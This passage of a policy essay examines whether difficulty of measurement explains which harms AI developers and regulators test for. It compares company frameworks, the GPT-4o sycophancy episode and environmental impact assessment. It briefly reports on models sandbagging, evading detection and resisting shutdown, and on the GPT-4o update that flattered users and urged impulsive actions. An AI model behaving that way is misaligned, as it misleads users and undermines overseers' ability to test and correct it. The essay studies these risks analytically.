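A risk can also be measurable without being suitable for a benchmark. Under one of OpenAI's definitions, a model reaches the highest self-improvement threshold when it has produced a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and has kept up that pace for several months. Google has a similar threshold for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress, and says it may draw on records of its own research as well as formal evaluations. Both companies are prepared to use evidence that builds up slowly in a real workplace. They already have these records, but a study of lost skills would need the cooperation of hospitals or employers.

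### Research categories and nuclear weapons

OpenAI puts some capabilities that don't meet all five criteria into "research categories". These could contribute to severe harm, but they either need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, or don't cause harm directly but could weaken the safeguards against other risks. They include sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) and a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and resist being shut down. OpenAI commits to working out how each could lead to harm, developing better measurements and publishing summaries where feasible. It may then move the category to the tracked list.

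One reasonable defence of the measurability criterion is that a threshold needs a test that shows when a model has crossed it. With a poor test, a company might halt a harmless model or release a dangerous one with misplaced confidence. Research categories at least make the company responsible for developing the missing test. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes OpenAI's tracked categories as areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards", so on this view a risk stays in a research category until it has both.

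The defence depends on whether OpenAI returns to the harms it set aside, and so far the evidence is mixed. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, sets out three tiers of capability for loss of control. The middle tier covers models that can reliably evade detection across various evaluation methods, which is close to what OpenAI had listed a year earlier as sandbagging and undermining safeguards. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, but it has at least written down what it would look for.

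The treatment of nuclear weapons has changed less. OpenAI demoted nuclear and radiological capabilities to a research category in April 2025 and gave two reasons. The first is that the knowledge needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. The second is that a chatbot can't remove physical obstacles, such as the need to obtain fissile material and specialised equipment. The *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats these reasons 13 months later in almost the same words.

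The first reason is about measurement, while the second suggests that the risk is less likely to materialise. OpenAI also judged nuclear risks to be of "substantially greater severity", apparently in comparison with radiological weapons such as dirty bombs. It therefore gave nuclear risks priority in its research, but it didn't set a threshold for nuclear capabilities. OpenAI does still test whether its models refuse dangerous requests about building weapons, but it doesn't routinely measure how much help a model could give if it didn't refuse.

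Governments can remove secrecy as an obstacle to testing. Anthropic had the US National Nuclear Security Administration test its models for sensitive nuclear information, and OpenAI says it will work with national security officials to assess the risk. An agreement with the right agency may let a company measure a harm it can't measure alone, even without any scientific advance.

The way companies group harms can hide this gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, but the two upper tiers mention only biological and chemical threats. Someone who read only the heading would conclude that OpenAI has a threshold for nuclear weapons. Auditors should therefore list the four types of weapon separately.

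### Two companies' decisions on manipulation

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and didn't make it a research category. It said that the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm and that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws requiring labels that show where online content came from. It didn't give difficulty of measurement as the reason.

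OpenAI also said it would deal with persuasion in other ways. It restricts the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying and investigates influence operations, and its Model Spec, a document on model behaviour, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key areas of risk.

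The stated reason depends heavily on OpenAI's definition of severity, which counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. If a manipulative model helped to rig an election, only the resulting deaths, injuries or economic damage would count, not the damage to democracy itself. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed used a broader definition of catastrophe that included intangible damage. This doesn't show that OpenAI dropped persuasion because it was hard to measure, but a definition of severity can favour countable harms before anyone considers whether a test exists.

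Five months later, Google moved in the opposite direction by introducing a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). Flynn, King and Dragan said the threshold built on Google's earlier research into how AI models manipulate people.

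Google, which doesn't list general criteria like OpenAI's, says in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that it chose the areas where early research suggested significant or severe risks were most likely to arise. These are CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined category for AI research and misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions). For each area, Google identifies the main routes to severe harm and then defines the minimum capabilities a model would need. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* includes damage to democracy among the possible outcomes of manipulation, and says the company concentrated on the high-risk areas that its own experts judged "least remote".

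The two companies disagree about whether manipulation could cause severe harm, and this affects testing. Google now tests for manipulation using methods that Akbulut and colleagues developed. Their finance tasks involved simulated investments, and their health tasks involved dietary supplements. The model was least effective at harmful manipulation on the health tasks.

King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, reports that success at manipulating people in one area didn't predict success in another. This makes it hard to summarise manipulation risk in a single score, since a reassuring result on supplements is weak evidence about investments. Testers therefore have to choose which situations to study, and the risk in any situation they leave out remains unmeasured. King also cautions that behaviour in these controlled experiments doesn't necessarily predict behaviour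 elsewhere. Google has released its materials so that others can run similar studies, and is looking for ethical ways to test more sensitive subjects, such as deeply held personal beliefs.

Google still calls its manipulation threshold "exploratory" and the research behind it "nascent", but by October 2026 its assessments of manipulation had become substantial. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives about 14 pages to manipulation, with sections on possible threats, test results and external testing. However, the part of the report on safeguards against misuse has sections only for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons.

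The April 2026 version of Google's framework introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set one for CBRN weapons and one for misalignment, but none for manipulation or cyberattacks. A model that could do moderate damage through manipulation therefore wouldn't cross any threshold. That version was still current in September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026), but Google says it may add more thresholds as its understanding of the threats develops.

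The two companies also treat slow harms differently. OpenAI won't track a harm that arrives slowly unless it is irremediable. Google expects manipulation to do its damage relatively slowly and thinks society could defend itself, so it doesn't require the most expensive security for the model, but it still takes the risk into account. OpenAI could adopt Google's approach without changing its own severity standard.

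### When the law puts a harm back on the list

The European Union's Code of Practice lists four systemic risks, including manipulation, and has a procedure for identifying others. OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the Code and with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI (2026) said when announcing it that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. But the new framework covers all four of the Code's risks, so manipulation came back into scope about a year after OpenAI had removed persuasion.

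OpenAI now defines manipulation risk as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations, election interference and other organised attempts to manipulate public opinion. For cyber offence, CBRN weapons and loss of control, it sets capability tiers and estimates the severity and probability of harm. It has no capability tiers for manipulation and says it is still at an early stage of developing a way to assess it.

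OpenAI also argues that testing before release is often the wrong approach, and that system-level measures, such as monitoring after release, are the best way to deal with many of these risks. That makes sense for an influence operation. A single post may be harmless and even accurate, and the damage comes from a thousand fake accounts publishing versions of it. A test of one conversation wouldn't reveal that coordination, but a company that monitors its users might notice it.

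The argument is less convincing for manipulation within a conversation, such as pressing someone into a bad investment. Researchers can test for that before release, as Google does. Monitoring after release detects a problem only once people have been exposed to it, and it doesn't give the company an agreed point at which to delay a model. The novelty of the field doesn't fully explain the missing tier either, since OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and Google has set an exploratory threshold for manipulation. OpenAI might reply that a rough threshold without a trusted test gives false comfort, but it would then have to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to loss of control.

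The Code therefore led OpenAI to add manipulation to its list but not to set a threshold for it. Lawmakers who want developers to test for a particular harm may have to require the evidence as well as name the risk.

Legal definitions of severity also have limits. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. These thresholds are far lower than those in the *Preparedness Framework*, so they include many smaller disasters. But the single-incident requirement excludes diffuse harms, such as a gradual loss of skill across a profession.

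Anthropic's early policies set capability levels and the protections each would require, which it called AI Safety Levels, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put those protections in place. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a substantial revision in February 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect in July, much of the text covers risk reports, including what they should contain and how outsiders review them. The AI Safety Levels appear in an appendix. Since April, according to Anthropic's record of changes, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold it to its public mission, has been able to request external reviews and has had to approve the reviewers. External reviewers could be well placed to notice a missing harm if they are allowed to comment on what a report leaves out.

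Government testers concentrate on much the same risks as the companies. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

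Difficulty of measurement can't explain the British decision on bias, because large benchmarks for bias already existed. The government was limiting the scope to security. The American wording is more ambiguous. "Demonstrable" could favour harms that have good tests, but the department may have meant risks that are real rather than speculative.

| Harm | Body or rules | In scope? | Threshold? | Stated reason |
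|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Yes, tracked | Yes | Meet all five criteria |
| Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | Meta, 2025 framework | Yes | Yes | Meet four criteria, which don't include measurability |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Research only | No | Classified information and physical barriers |
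| Nuclear and radiological weapons | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Yes, within CBRN | Upper tiers mention only biological and chemical threats | Classified information and physical barriers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Google | Yes, within CBRN | Yes, shared across CBRN | Among the areas where serious risks seem most likely |
| Persuasion | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | No | No | Doesn't fit the definition of severe harm or the criteria |
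| Harmful manipulation | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Yes | No | Assessment at an early stage; monitoring after release often works better |
| Harmful manipulation | Google | Yes | Yes, exploratory | Misuse could cause large-scale harm |
| Loss of control | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Yes | Yes, mostly exploratory | People might be unable to direct, change or shut down a model |
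| CBRN, cyber offence, manipulation, loss of control | EU Code of Practice | Yes | Developers set their own | Named as systemic risks |
| Bias | UK AI Security Institute | Not a focus | Not applicable | Focus on risks with security implications |
| Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Yes | Not applicable | "Demonstrable" risks to national security |
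| Gradual loss of skill | OpenAI and Google frameworks | Not listed | No | None given for this harm |

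## Whether measurability causes the gaps

OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, and the British government said it set bias aside to concentrate on security. Neither gave difficulty of measurement as a reason. But organisations don't always state their real reasons, and a harm that is hard to measure may also be one that a company would rather not investigate. Testing whether measurability causes the gaps requires an explanation of how it could, and cases where measurability and the other possible causes would lead to different results.

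### A worker with two tasks

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built an economic model of workers whose employer can measure some of their tasks better than others. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Exams can measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, and critics argue that teachers paid this way would neglect whatever the exam leaves out.

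In the simplest version, the tasks are separate, so working harder at one doesn't make the other more tiring. The employer sees only a measure of performance, which equals the worker's effort, $t$, plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The worker gets a fixed salary plus $\alpha$ for each unit of measured performance. Suppose each unit of effort is worth 1 to the employer, and effort of $t$ costs the worker $t^2/2$. The worker will increase effort until a little more would cost as much as it earns, which happens at $t = \alpha$.

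A higher reward brings more effort, but it also makes the worker's income depend more on luck. People who dislike risk want compensation for that, and in the model it comes to $r\sigma^2\alpha^2/2$, where $r$ is the worker's risk aversion. The combined gain to employer and worker is therefore

$$\alpha - \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{r\sigma^2\alpha^2}{2}$$

which is largest when

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + r\sigma^2}$$

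If $r\sigma^2$ is 0.25 for a well-measured task and 4 for a badly measured one, the best rewards are 0.8 and 0.2. The worker then puts four times as much effort into the first task, although the employer values both equally. Neither has made a mistake, since a bigger reward for the second task would cost the employer more in compensation for risk than the extra work is worth.

In most jobs, though, time spent on one task is taken from the other, so rewarding the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. If the employer can't measure a task at all, they can't reward it directly, and the only way to protect it with pay is to reward the measured task less.

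Let $c$ stand for how strongly the tasks compete, from 0 (separate) to 1 (effort on one is a perfect substitute for effort on the other). With the same values and costs as before, and a second task that nobody can measure, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward on the measured task becomes

$$\alpha = \frac{1-c}{1 + r\sigma^2(1-c^2)}$$

With $r\sigma^2$ at 0.25, the best reward is 0.8 when the tasks are separate, about 0.42 when $c$ is 0.5, and zero when $c$ is 1, which means the worker gets a flat salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without any incentive, so a flat salary can still produce good work. They use this to explain why home-renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time. The bonus would lead the builder to take less care and give less helpful advice, which the homeowner can't measure, so it's a bad idea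 even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

The employer can also split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom find it best to give one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest.

In the model, hard-to-measure work doesn't always lose out, because a careful employer can protect it. It is at risk when the employer ignores the competition between tasks and sets a reward of 0.8 on the measured task, when the best reward is 0.42.

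### How well evaluation teams fit the model

An evaluation team has a limited number of weeks before a release, so its tasks compete for time. A manager can easily see whether the team ran all the planned benchmarks, but will find it much harder to judge how well a researcher worked out the ways a model might affect lonely users.

The model fits evaluators poorly in other ways. They mostly earn salaries, not a fee per benchmark, although promotions and budgets may work a little like the reward in the model. More importantly, the noise in the model affects how well the worker's performance can be measured, which is different from how hard a harm is to measure. A manager could confirm that a team had done a careful two-year study of doctors' skills even if the result was as ambiguous as the colonoscopy findings. The noise is also fixed in the model, whereas part of an evaluator's job is to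 reduce it.

The model also assumes that the employer values both tasks. If a company has little to gain from learning about a harm, it will put little effort into testing for it, even if the test is easy. Commercial incentives, rather than measurability, would then explain the gap.

The model may fit better one level up, with the developer as the worker. Customers, investors and regulators can see the scores a developer publishes but usually can't see what it never looked into. If they reward good scores heavily, the developer may put less effort into everything else. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) instead applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to the AI system itself, which its designers train to do well on whatever they measure.

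### Old tests, short deadlines and thresholds

Measurability could also shape a suite in ways that have nothing to do with rewards.

Reusing a test is easier than building one. A team might need six months to build a good test of emotional dependence but only an afternoon to run an old toxicity benchmark on a new model. One company evaluator told Reuel and colleagues that designing new frameworks was "incredibly time consuming". An old test also comes with scores for older models, so a developer can show improvement, and that advantage grows with every release. This is one way a skew toward easily measured harms could increase over time. Ease of reuse can't fully explain the gaps, however, since most developers don't report results even from the bias benchmarks that already exist.

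Frequent releases favour tests that give quick answers. In GPT-4o's first year, OpenAI made five major updates to the model in ChatGPT, or roughly one every ten weeks. A study that followed users for six months would have reported on a version that OpenAI had already replaced. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes that even evaluations involving people mostly use them as outside judges of a model's answers. Tight deadlines are a weaker excuse for not running long studies when a harm depends more on people's habits than on one version's details. If relying on any competent chatbot erodes a skill, a study of last year's model is still informative.

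A measurement can be fast without being automated. Companies test new versions on real users, but they measure what those users do within days, such as which of two answers they prefer. A decline in someone's judgment might take a year to appear.

A harm that has no score can't trigger a rule to stop when a score exceeds a set level. OpenAI's framework has this limitation because it tracks only risks that can be measured. But a score isn't enough to stop a release. In spring 2025 OpenAI already had evaluations for hallucination and deception, and by its own account it used them more to follow progress than to block launches.

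### Hard and soft evidence

People may give too much weight to whatever comes with a number, even when they have no deadline and nothing to gain. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe argued this in 1971, in response to a lawyer and a statistician who had proposed a way to help jurors combine statistical evidence with other evidence.

Their example was a murder. A man had quarrelled with his girlfriend, and investigators found a palm print like his on the knife that killed her. Such prints occur in one person in a thousand. The proposal was that each juror should first estimate the probability of guilt from the other evidence, $p$, and then update it with Bayes' theorem. If a guilty man would certainly leave such a print, and $q$ is the chance of finding one if he is innocent, the new probability of guilt is

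$$\frac{p}{p + q(1-p)}$$

A juror who began at 25% and used one in a thousand for $q$ would end at 99.7%.

Tribe objected that a guilty man might have worn gloves or wiped the knife, and that an innocent man's print might be there because someone had framed him. The formula can include these possibilities, but nobody knows what numbers to give them, and the proposal left them out. If there is a 5% chance that an innocent man in this position has been framed, $q$ rises from 0.001 to 0.051, and the probability of guilt falls from 99.7% to about 87%.

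Tribe called this the dwarfing of soft variables and summed up the attitude behind it as "If you can't count it, it doesn't exist." He suspected that two experts had missed the obvious risk of a frame-up because it was awkward to fit into the formula, though he couldn't prove that this was the reason.

People deciding whether to release a model are in a similar position to Tribe's jurors. They may have fifty precise scores and one colleague's worry that something is wrong. If Tribe is right, they will give the worry too little weight even when they want to avoid harm.

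### What the rival explanations predict

Five other explanations could account for similar gaps. Each leads to different predictions than measurability does in at least some cases, and each has some evidence that does not fit it well.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Awkward evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Measurability | Harms with cheap, accepted measures get tested, and coverage doesn't fall while the measures remain available | Reporting on energy use fell |
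| Severity | The gravest harms get the most testing, even if it is expensive | Experts rated power centralisation almost as severe as weapons and cyberattacks, but OpenAI doesn't track it |
| Commercial interest | Companies test what helps them sell a product and avoid looking into harms that come with heavier use | OpenAI's cyber testing led it to pause some of its own work with Astra |
| Reputation | Companies test for outputs that would embarrass them and keep quiet about unflattering results | Companies publish alarming results on cyberattacks, although these also advertise a capable model |
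| Politics | Coverage changes when the political mood does, with no change in methods | Bias reporting fell in 2024 and recovered in late 2025 |
| Legal duty | Coverage appears when a law takes effect and follows its wording | Companies tested for help with biological weapons before the law required it |

None of these facts rules out an explanation as a contributing cause. They count against treating any of the six as the only one.

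Sensitive content was the best-covered harm in the audit by Reuel and colleagues, but several explanations predict this. Such content is easy to recognise in a single answer, embarrassing if a journalist finds it, and bad for sales to businesses. Its high coverage is therefore weak evidence for any one of these causes over the others.

### What developers and evaluators say

Reuel and colleagues held their ten interviews in September and October 2025, and each lasted 45 to 90 minutes. Five interviewees worked at companies, two at nonprofits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation.

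Some evaluators blamed the gaps on the difficulty of measurement. One at a startup said that people know more about sensitive content and so pay more attention to measuring it, while the other categories are "fairly nebulous and hard to measure". The same person thought that sensitive content becomes easier to define once evaluators settle on a particular cultural background. An evaluator at another company complained that most categories of social impact lack meaningful tests.

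A university researcher said that bias depends heavily on context and that "there are no evals" for it. Outsiders have published hundreds, so the statement is literally false, though the researcher may have meant that no test covers bias in the particular settings where people use a model. But a mistaken belief that a harm can't be measured could discourage testing as much as a real obstacle would, and it would be much easier to correct.

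Others gave reasons that had nothing to do with measurement. Someone who works on model design at an American company said that bias wasn't a priority and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". The university researcher said companies concentrate on toxicity because they already manage it as a corporate risk, whereas bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to their reputation. A company evaluator said the motives for testing included regulation, compliance and wanting to know about risks before deciding which to accept. A nonprofit employee mentioned a shortage of research staff.

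The political explanation for bias is plausible but doesn't fit the dates very well. Most of the fall in developers' average bias score came in 2024, before the change of US administration in January 2025, and the score rose sharply in the quarter when the interviews began. Perhaps companies anticipated the change, or perhaps this person's employer wasn't typical.

Ten interviews can show that a motive exists but not how common it is. Reuel and colleagues found interviewees through their own contacts and then those people's contacts, and one of the researchers picked the quotations. The questions may also have influenced the answers. Interviewers showed people graphs of the reporting trends before asking them to explain the trends. When they asked about barriers, they gave time, legal risk, harm to reputation or investor relations, and resources as examples. They had just asked how feasible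 each category was to evaluate, so answers about feasibility and answers about these other barriers were both at least partly prompted.

That feasibility question could be more useful than the quotations. People were asked to rate each category from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very hard), and also to rate its importance. With ratings from a few hundred evaluators, researchers could check whether, among harms the same evaluators consider equally important, the harder ones are more likely to lack tests.

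### Energy use and data work

Reuel and colleagues attribute the sparse reporting on privacy and data work mainly to a lack of reliable methods, and the fall in environmental reporting to a change in priorities.

Environmental reporting is the clearest evidence that measurability isn't the only cause of the gaps. Energy use and emissions didn't become harder to measure in principle, but reporting on them fell sharply. In the third quarter of 2025, at most two of the 11 release reports included any information on environmental impact.

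Measuring emissions can be difficult. An interviewee pointed out that the impact depends on the data centre's location, which some compute providers won't tell their customers. This might explain why a small developer reports only its hardware, but not why it reports nothing. Despite the difficulty, Google and Mistral released environmental information about Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large roughly six to eighteen months after launch.

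Industry developers also report less on environmental costs, averaging 0.59, against 1.50 for academic developers and 1.33 for nonprofits. Incentives seem a more natural explanation for this than ease of measurement. A company that discloses its chips and training time lets competitors estimate how much computing power it used, and it may also worry about looking bad. However, the academic and nonprofit groups are small, with eight and 12 models, and academics and nonprofits may train smaller models on computers whose power use is easier to track.

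All this evidence concerns reporting. Companies pay electricity bills, so they presumably still know a good deal about their energy use.

Classifying data work as a problem of method is less convincing. A lack of methods doesn't explain why so few developers publish even basic facts about pay, though researchers may lack a good way to assess the psychological toll of moderating violent content, especially when the moderators work for a contractor. Outsiders have produced privacy evaluations, so a shortage of methods can't fully explain why most developers reported none. In both cases, difficulty may prevent a thorough evaluation and also serve as an excuse for not publishing a basic one.

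### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

In April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The account describes in unusual detail what OpenAI measured and what it did with the results.

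The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of earlier answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This resembles the two-task model, with the AI system as the worker. Training rewarded approval more strongly, and approval competes with honesty when the honest answer is unwelcome. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

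Before release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. It checked for safety problems, mostly direct harms by malicious users. It also ran an A/B test, which compared the ratings, preferences and usage of a small group trying the new version with those of other users. The automated evaluations of behaviour generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model.

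Experienced OpenAI staff also spent time talking to the model, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI says the staff didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that OpenAI's own Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy. OpenAI had therefore identified the harm, and the gap arose later, when someone had to build a test and put it into use.

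OpenAI then had to weigh good scores against a few people's unease. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to treat problems with behaviour, including hallucination, deception and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was proxies or qualitative signals, and even if A/B tests looked good. So a company can choose to block a release over a harm it can't measure precisely, though OpenAI hadn't done so before.

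Tribe's argument fits this account closely, but commercial interest could also explain it. Four employees said that users preferred answers from the version that became the update, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report syndicated in Khaleej Times. The Decoder's summary of the same reporting, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, says that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success. Because returning users are also commercially valuable, it would be hard to tell whether OpenAI prioritised these numbers because they were measurable or because they were good for business.

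The two accounts also differ on what the testers noticed. The Decoder says the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. If so, OpenAI had a specific warning about a known problem, and the lack of a test is a weaker excuse. If OpenAI's account is right, testers had only a vague impression, and a score might have helped them explain it.

Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) that OpenAI hadn't run the right tests and should have had some for sycophancy. But he also asked what those tests would have shown. A bad score might not have changed the decision to launch, because OpenAI had scores for hallucination and deception at the time and didn't normally let them block a launch.

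### When interest comes before measurement

People started to care about sycophancy in the last week of April 2025, though it hadn't become easier to measure. OpenAI began adding evaluations within days, and researchers at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford proposed a benchmark called Elephant and found some sycophancy in every language model they tested, according to VentureBeat's *After GPT-4o backlash, researchers benchmark models on moral endorsement*. The tests exist because of a scandal, but an auditor who looked only at the situation afterwards might conclude that developers test for sycophancy because good tests exist.

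Fear of a catastrophe can have the same effect, and companies have supported costly laboratory trials to learn whether AI helps novices with biology. Companies can also drop a harm that they have some way to measure. Adler says his team built tests of whether ChatGPT could persuade people to vote a certain way, yet OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in the same month as the sycophancy episode.

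Some harms are hard to measure partly because nobody has funded better ways to measure them. In those cases, the difficulty is a symptom of neglect, and the cause is what companies, customers and governments care about. Giving developers a free test may then achieve little unless they also have a reason to run it.

But interest doesn't make all harms equally testable. In the same account, OpenAI named emotional over-reliance as a concern and said its research on the problem hadn't yet become part of the release process. The episode drew attention to both problems, but the test OpenAI said it was adding was for sycophancy. Flattery shows up in a single answer, whereas reliance develops over weeks or months. This is one pair of harms at one company, and OpenAI may have put sycophancy first because users were complaining about it. More comparisons like this could separate the effect of measurability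 from other explanations. If researchers collected a few dozen incidents that each drew attention to two harms, and the easier one to measure usually entered the test suite first, public attention alone wouldn't explain the pattern.

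## What environmental impact assessment shows about choosing what to study

Environmental assessors have been choosing which effects to study for more than fifty years, and many of their reports, known as impact statements, are public, so researchers can see which effects got little attention. Some of those effects were hard to measure and others were easy, so the reports can help researchers distinguish neglect due to difficulty of measurement from neglect due to other causes.

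### Too broad and too narrow

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), passed in 1970, requires federal agencies to report on the environmental effects of certain projects before approving them. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) explains that the law gives little guidance on what the reports should contain, so courts and a White House council gradually added requirements.

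Scoping was meant to rein in the sprawling early studies, but Mulvihill thinks it has mostly just narrowed assessments. He lists large gaps in ecological knowledge among the obstacles to better scoping, which fits the measurability explanation. He also describes an ingrained preference for short-term thinking, with governments planning around budgets and elections and companies usually making five-year plans.

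Other specialists complain that scoping doesn't narrow assessments enough. Bond, Retief and colleagues (2024), in *What would environmental impact assessment look like if we started from scratch*, cite a 1996 international review that found assessors were good at collecting concerns but struggled to discard the minor ones.

Both complaints can be right. An assessor may write a chapter on every familiar topic, from bats to traffic noise, but consider only the land inside the site fence during the years the site operates. The statement would be very long and still miss the worst effects.

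Snell and Cowell (2006), in *Scoping in environmental impact assessment*, describe scoping in the UK as a conflict between precaution and efficiency. A cautious assessor would investigate a possible harm even on thin evidence, whereas an efficient one would spend money only on effects likely to matter to the decision. The practitioners they studied mostly defended their choices as efficient. Their reasons for keeping the public out of scoping were that it was too early to consult people, and that doing so would cause delay or might confuse them.

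Yet these practitioners tended to include topics rather than drop them, mainly because they feared a legal challenge. Snell and Cowell found that this fear reinforced standard lists of topics and did little to encourage research into new, indirect or cumulative risks. An AI company could fall into the same habit by running twenty familiar benchmarks on every model so that nobody could ask why one was missing.

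### What 68 impact statements left out

*Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) examined 68 statements from seven places: British Columbia, California, the Mexican state of Veracruz, Brazil, England and Wales, Queensland, and New Zealand. It used the ten most recent statements from most of these places, and nearly all dated from 2012 to 2015.

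The statements reported medians of two significant impacts from the project itself and zero significant cumulative impacts, which arise when a project's effects combine with those of other projects. By the time of the study, officials had approved 78% of the projects and rejected 4%, and were still considering the rest.

These low counts don't prove bias, because the process may discourage the most damaging projects before anyone writes a statement. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this, so they looked at how assessors had reached their conclusions.

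Nine of the statements concerned mines at risk of acid drainage, in which exposed rock makes water acidic. Studies have found that this can continue for decades or centuries after a mine closes. Eight of the nine statements considered only the short term, in most cases no more than four years after closure, and the exception was the statement for a mine in British Columbia.

The assessors could have consulted existing research and noted that acid drainage might last eighty years, even though nobody can predict a particular stream's acidity that far ahead with much precision. They may have trusted the treatment planned at every mine, although according to scientific reviews, treatment often fails without maintenance. The developer's interest seems to explain the short assessment period better than measurability does, because a longer period could reveal costs that the developer would rather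 not discuss. Singh and colleagues didn't investigate motives, so this is only an inference. All nine statements listed "acid drainage" as an impact, but the choice of period can exclude most of a listed harm from the assessment.

In all seven places, several statements also assessed wildlife within boundaries that didn't follow the range of the species or population. Singh and colleagues couldn't count how often this happened, because many statements didn't specify which population they meant. For the species they checked, they found the ranges in public sources, so a lack of data does little to excuse the choice of boundaries. Cost may have been the main reason, since surveying a site and its surroundings is cheaper than surveying a whole range.

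### Cumulative effects

Measurability more convincingly explains why assessments neglect cumulative effects. Suppose ten projects each destroy 3% of a wetland, and assessors treat any loss below 5% as insignificant. All ten projects would pass, although together they would destroy 30%. These losses are easy to add up, but real effects can also make each other worse or partly cancel out, which makes their total harder to measure.

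Only 4% of the 68 statements explicitly considered whether effects might interact in this way, and another 15% considered effects that simply add together. Another 53% described a method that didn't mention interactions, and the remaining 28% reported results without explaining the method. Assessors who described a method usually looked for places where the areas disturbed by different projects overlapped. These overlaps are much easier to map than, for example, how noise from several energy projects and passing tankers affects the same whales.

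*Addressing environmental inequalities*, a British science report, found no standard way to define or measure cumulative impacts. Most of the quantitative studies it considered covered one impact at a time. *Shedding Light on a Dark Art* (Durning and Broderick, 2020) calls global practice in this area poor and quotes a comparison with weather forecasting.

Difficulty is only part of the explanation. Singh and colleagues point to existing frameworks that assessors can use even when interactions are hard to identify. *Demystifying Cumulative Effects* (2020), published by the British professional body IEMA, reports that guidance was growing but practitioners remained uncertain about what to do.

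A lack of legal duty doesn't explain the problem either, at least in the UK. *Same Space, Different Standards*, a review of assessments for marine mammals, notes that UK rules make cumulative assessment mandatory for certain types of project and use the same wording for different industries. Yet *Obligations and aspirations* evaluated cumulative assessments for the largest offshore wind farms in UK waters and found that they didn't meet the needs of the officials who manage cumulative effects.

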